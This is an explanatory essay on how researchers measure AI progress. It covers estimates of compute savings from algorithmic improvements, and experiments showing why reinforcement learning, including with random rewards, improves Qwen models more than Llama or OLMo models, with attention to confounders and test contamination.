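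In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in 2026, Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. This guess covers data and post-training as well as algorithms. Ho bases it partly on several studies that found fast progress using different approaches. But those studies also relied on released models, so the same hidden differences between developers could have biased all of them.

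### Undoing the inventions one at a time

Whitfill's first suggested remedy is to run experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold saving by testing the inventions behind it. They ran ablations, training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included newer optimisers, activation functions and ways of tracking word order.

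Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, including the change from the older LSTM architecture to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. When the researchers combined the improvements in one model, the actual factor was 7.9. Some improvements evidently solved the same problem, so a model that already had one gained less from another. Combining separate estimates of the effects of training choices can therefore exaggerate their joint effect, even if every estimate comes from a controlled experiment.

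Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing factor comes from inventions that save more compute in larger models. Suppose loss falls with compute at an exponent of *p* for an old method and *q* for a new one. The factor by which the new method reduces compute is then proportional to

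compute^(1 − p/q)

If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If the exponent rises from 0.08 to 0.10, the saving grows with the fifth root of compute, so a million times as much compute makes the saving 16 times as large.

Their experiments showed such a difference between LSTMs and Transformers. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss reached by tiny models and 29-fold at a lower loss, and it would be about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The later improvements to Transformers, by contrast, saved about the same share of compute at every size tested.

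When the results are extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better division of compute between parameters and data, which developers adopted after 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate.

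The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a trend over calendar time also includes the effect of scale. In the example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the compute saving from a single invention would appear to grow by 33 percent each year, even if nobody improved the invention. In a regression that assumes the same saving at every scale, this growth would look like a steady stream of new ideas.

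The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern Transformers that use only part of the network for each word gain about 63 percent a year over LSTMs as compute grows. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their rate of progress is zero.

The weak point is the extrapolation from small training runs to much larger ones. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times less than the training runs to which the result is applied. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still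 accounted for most of the total. They acknowledge, however, that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did.

### Better algorithms or better data

Neither the regression nor these ablations tested how much of the progress came from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of seven public training recipes and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. They could therefore separate the effects of recipe and data, which always change together in released models.

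At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold compute saving over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold saving. Together they gave a saving of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The 15-fold total is again much less than the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate effects.

| Estimate | Evidence | Period | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on 231 published models | 2014–2023 | 22,000-fold |
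| The same, with Whitfill's ninefold correction | Difference between two exponents | 2014–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Ablations and published estimates | 2012–2023 | 76-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | Extrapolation from small models | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold |
| Patel and Han | Controlled runs on small models | 2019–2025 | About 15-fold |

The rows cover different periods and measure different things, but the experiments are evidence against both extremes. Even tiny models show more progress than the ninefold correction implies, and no experiment has directly measured a saving close to 22,000-fold. The amount of compute at which researchers measure progress seems to matter at least as much as the dates they compare.

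Patel and Han suspect that their estimate is low because some improvements matter only in larger models. But data quality could matter less in larger models, since small models have little room for text that doesn't help them. Patel and Han measured performance as an average over ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and the developers of the newest text collection used a classifier to select text that should improve a model's performance. Some of the 12-fold saving may therefore come from preparing the models for the test. Fine-tuning all of these models on the same practice questions before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show how much of the saving remains.

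## Why the same reinforcement learning helps one model more than another

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improves some base models far more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same training on a number puzzle, and one then solved about twice as many puzzles as the other. They proposed a cause for the gap and tested it by changing the weaker model, so their evidence came from an experiment as well as a comparison of released models.

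In the puzzle, Countdown, a player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters. Both did badly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

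Gandhi and colleagues noticed four habits in Qwen's answers that human problem solvers also have:

- Verification, or checking a result against the target.
- Backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting, or aiming for a useful intermediate number first.
- Backward chaining, or working back from the target to the given numbers.

They had GPT-4o-mini count these habits in the models' answers. Even before the reinforcement learning, all four were much more common in Qwen's answers than in Llama's. They hypothesized that a model needs some of these habits to begin with, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what it already does in some of its successful answers.

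### Two models and too many explanations

Any other difference between Qwen and Llama could explain the gap as well as this hypothesis does. Alibaba may have trained Qwen on more arithmetic or puzzles, or the two models may split numbers into tokens differently. Like the comparison of davinci with text-davinci-002, this one has only one model on each side, so the E-value of 3.4 does almost nothing to rule out these explanations.

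Comparing only two models can leave many irrelevant traits as possible causes. Suppose a researcher lists 40 traits that have nothing to do with learning Countdown, and each model has each trait with a probability of one half. A trait looks like a possible cause if Qwen has it and Llama doesn't. This happens a quarter of the time, so about ten of the 40 will fit. With six unrelated models, a trait must match all six results, and on average only 0.6 of the 40 would do so by chance.

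### Giving Llama the missing habits

Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown games with worked solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the solutions, following instructions to use particular habits. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance, so Llama's architecture, size and original training data did not make it unable to learn the game through reinforcement learning. But the examples also gave Llama practice with correct solutions and taught it to write longer answers, and either could have helped.

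The researchers then primed Llama with solutions that showed the same habits but reached wrong answers. It did just as well after reinforcement learning, so the benefit did not depend on seeing correct solutions. But Llama had still practised writing at length, which gives a model more space to work through a problem.

Two control versions tested the effect of length. One contained no reasoning, and the other replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. Llama then reached only about 30 to 35 percent, much as it had without priming, so length alone wasn't enough. But filler is a weak substitute for reasoning, so these controls can't show whether Llama would have learned as much from sensible step-by-step solutions with no checking or backtracking.

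The last intervention came closer to testing that, and it also removed the practice on Countdown before reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the four habits and others that showed very little of them. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers, then trained one copy of Llama on each set of 8.3 million tokens. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on the habit-rich text performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.

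This comparison holds the amount of text, its format and the rewriting model constant, but pages that show someone checking their work may also explain things more clearly or cover different topics. For the habit-rich set only, the researchers told the larger Qwen model to make sure the habits appeared, so that set may also have picked up more of Qwen's own way of reasoning.

The experiments provide better evidence about the four habits as a group than about each one. All five of the main priming sets included backtracking, so the experiments can't show whether any of the other habits would have worked without it. When Llama learned all four together, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two weakened.

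### Whether the habits did cause the gap

Giving Llama the habits shows that they can produce a gap as large as the one between the models. It doesn't show that they caused the actual gap, because Qwen may have had another advantage that would have been enough without them.

In a hypothetical case, a model reaches 60 percent after reinforcement learning if it has either the four habits or earlier practice with number puzzles, and 30 percent if it has neither.

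| | No earlier puzzle practice | Earlier puzzle practice |
|---|---|---|
| Without the habits | 30% (Llama) | 60% |
| With the habits | 60% | 60% (Qwen) |

Suppose Qwen has two advantages over Llama, its habits and something else. If either advantage were enough for a model to reach 60 percent, giving Llama the habits would close the gap, but taking them away from Qwen would change nothing. If a model needed both, giving Llama the habits would change nothing, but taking them away from Qwen would halve its score. Changing both models therefore helps distinguish these cases.

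One of Gandhi and colleagues' results comes close to such a test. When they primed Qwen with examples that contained no reasoning, it stopped exploring the habits and learned less well. This supports the hypothesis, but the priming taught Qwen to skip reasoning entirely, so the loss of the four habits may not be what weakened its learning. The experiments that recreated the newer models' lead by fine-tuning older ones also left the cause uncertain, until giving both groups equal practice removed the lead.

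### Improvement from random rewards

Gandhi and colleagues compared models under the same reward, while Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, changed the reward and found that some models improve even when it carries no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems on which it scored 49.4 percent before training. The last column of the table is a simple subtraction that treats the random reward as a placebo.

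| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Gain beyond random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 5.7 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 0 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | −7.6 |

The placebo result suggests that most of the 27-point gain from the second reward would have happened anyway. A researcher who tested only that reward might conclude that a model can teach itself mathematics by agreeing with its own majority answer. The smaller differences in the last column may be due to chance, because a score of about 70 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of 2 points even if training always produces the same model.

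Other model families responded very differently. Shao and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families in the same way. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse. The researchers also tested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on the others.

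An improvement in one model family is therefore not enough to show that a reward teaches reasoning. Many studies had relied mainly or entirely on Qwen models, which were popular for their open weights and strong mathematics. A summary of the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing across families and including a meaningless reward as a control.

Part of the apparent gain may also come from measuring the starting score too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below the official or standardised result for the same model. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting point. Prompts alone can make a difference this large. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant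 prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as the random rewards did.

### How a coin toss could teach anything

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, these changes should cancel out on average.

Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from gaining anything more once it has moved a word's probability past a limit, here about 20 percent in either direction. They calculated that with random rewards, clipping tends to push a word's probability back down after it rises past the limit and back up after it falls past it. But a word with a probability of 85 percent can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it to 102 percent. It therefore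 receives only the upward pushes, and the model drifts towards whatever it already tends to write.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code, although it could not run it. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. If code answers had stayed equally accurate, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. This estimate assumes that the problems Qwen had been answering without code were no harder to solve in code than the ones it already answered that way.

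Shao and colleagues then tested the effects of increasing and discouraging the use of code. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, so more code can produce a gain. They also repeated some of the training with rewards only for answers that contained no Python. The reward for boxed answers then stopped helping, which suggests that it had raised scores by increasing the use of code. But the reward for wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

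*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of clipping. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of word choices, and random rewards often improved the model when clipping was off. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable gain without clipping, though some of their unclipped runs also reached high scores by chance.

### Whether Qwen had seen the test

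In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation: Qwen had already seen the test problems, and random rewards helped it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8 percent. On a newer test, neither model completed any of the problems.

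This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the problems, but it doesn't show that memorisation caused the improvement. To test that, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They concluded that the main cause was contamination, meaning the presence of test problems in the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised shortcuts.

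Unlike the MATH-500 problems, the new ones were long calculations with many decimal places, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed because a useful habit such as writing code helps less on such problems, rather than because they were new. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, including the MATH-500 problems in the data for only one, and then give both random rewards.

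Chen and colleagues argue that contamination is not the explanation. Random rewards had made ordinary Llama models worse, but they helped a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. In one run without clipping, that version's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, then collapsed when training became unstable. This shows that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but it is weaker evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both the original Llama and the stronger model had seen MATH-500.

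Their other evidence is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, did not make similar gains. But Shao and colleagues had found that this model improved with random rewards after a slow start. Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because more of their answers are right, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

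### The same model before and after new data

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 rather than models from different families. The first checkpoint is from the end of main pretraining, and the second is from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training, when the developers had switched to more carefully chosen data. The checkpoints share a developer, an architecture, a size and nearly all of their training.

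The researchers had each checkpoint write answers to arithmetic word problems, assigned rewards at random, and trained both checkpoints on each set of answers. The table shows results on newly generated problems, averaged over 16 runs.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Score before | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 |
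| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the number of mistakes that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. Memorised test answers can't explain these gains either, because the problems were new. Training on those 5 billion tokens made the model easier to improve, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the new data was responsible.

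In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions used in training with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised the score of a somewhat later checkpoint from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, the checkpoint never scored above 23 percent. The model can't have learned new mathematics from meaningless questions, so the training must have helped it use abilities it already had. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

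The gains varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. When the later checkpoint generated its own answers throughout training, random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points, but only four of the eight runs reached 59 percent or more. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation may help explain why Shao and colleagues found little benefit in the finished OLMo 2.

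Mao and colleagues found a similar order in OLMo 3. Correct rewards began to work before random ones, and large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training than in OLMo 2. In SmolLM2, a smaller model from another developer, correct rewards helped substantially but random ones stayed weak. Together with the distilled Llama result, these findings show that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family, but how much they help depends heavily on the model's earlier training.

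### Testing the explanation in a third family

A gap between two released models can suggest a cause, and adding that cause to the weaker model can show that it is enough to produce the gap. The next step is to predict the result in a third model family that wasn't used to form the hypothesis. If a researcher looks for the cause only after seeing that result, the third family just adds another difference to explain.

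Writing code evidently helps a model at mathematics only when the model writes it well, which a comparison of two models could not have shown. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 percent of its answers and OLMo2-7B wrote none, so someone comparing only these two might conclude that writing code makes a model better at mathematics. Forcing Qwen to write more code would seem to confirm this. But a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, and those answers were right only 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers in words. When Shao and colleagues rewarded this model for boxed answers without Python, it gained 8.9 points, although the same reward without the ban on Python had made it worse.

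Gandhi and colleagues completed the first two steps but did not test a third family. A researcher could do so by counting the four habits in several other base models and predicting, before training any of them, which would learn Countdown best. Each model would need several training runs, given how much Mao and colleagues' results varied. If a model with few of the habits learned as well as Qwen, the habits could not be necessary, although they might still be one way to make a model easier to train. If the predictions held, the researcher could remove the habits from one of the successful models, leaving the rest of its reasoning intact, to find out whether its success had depended on them.
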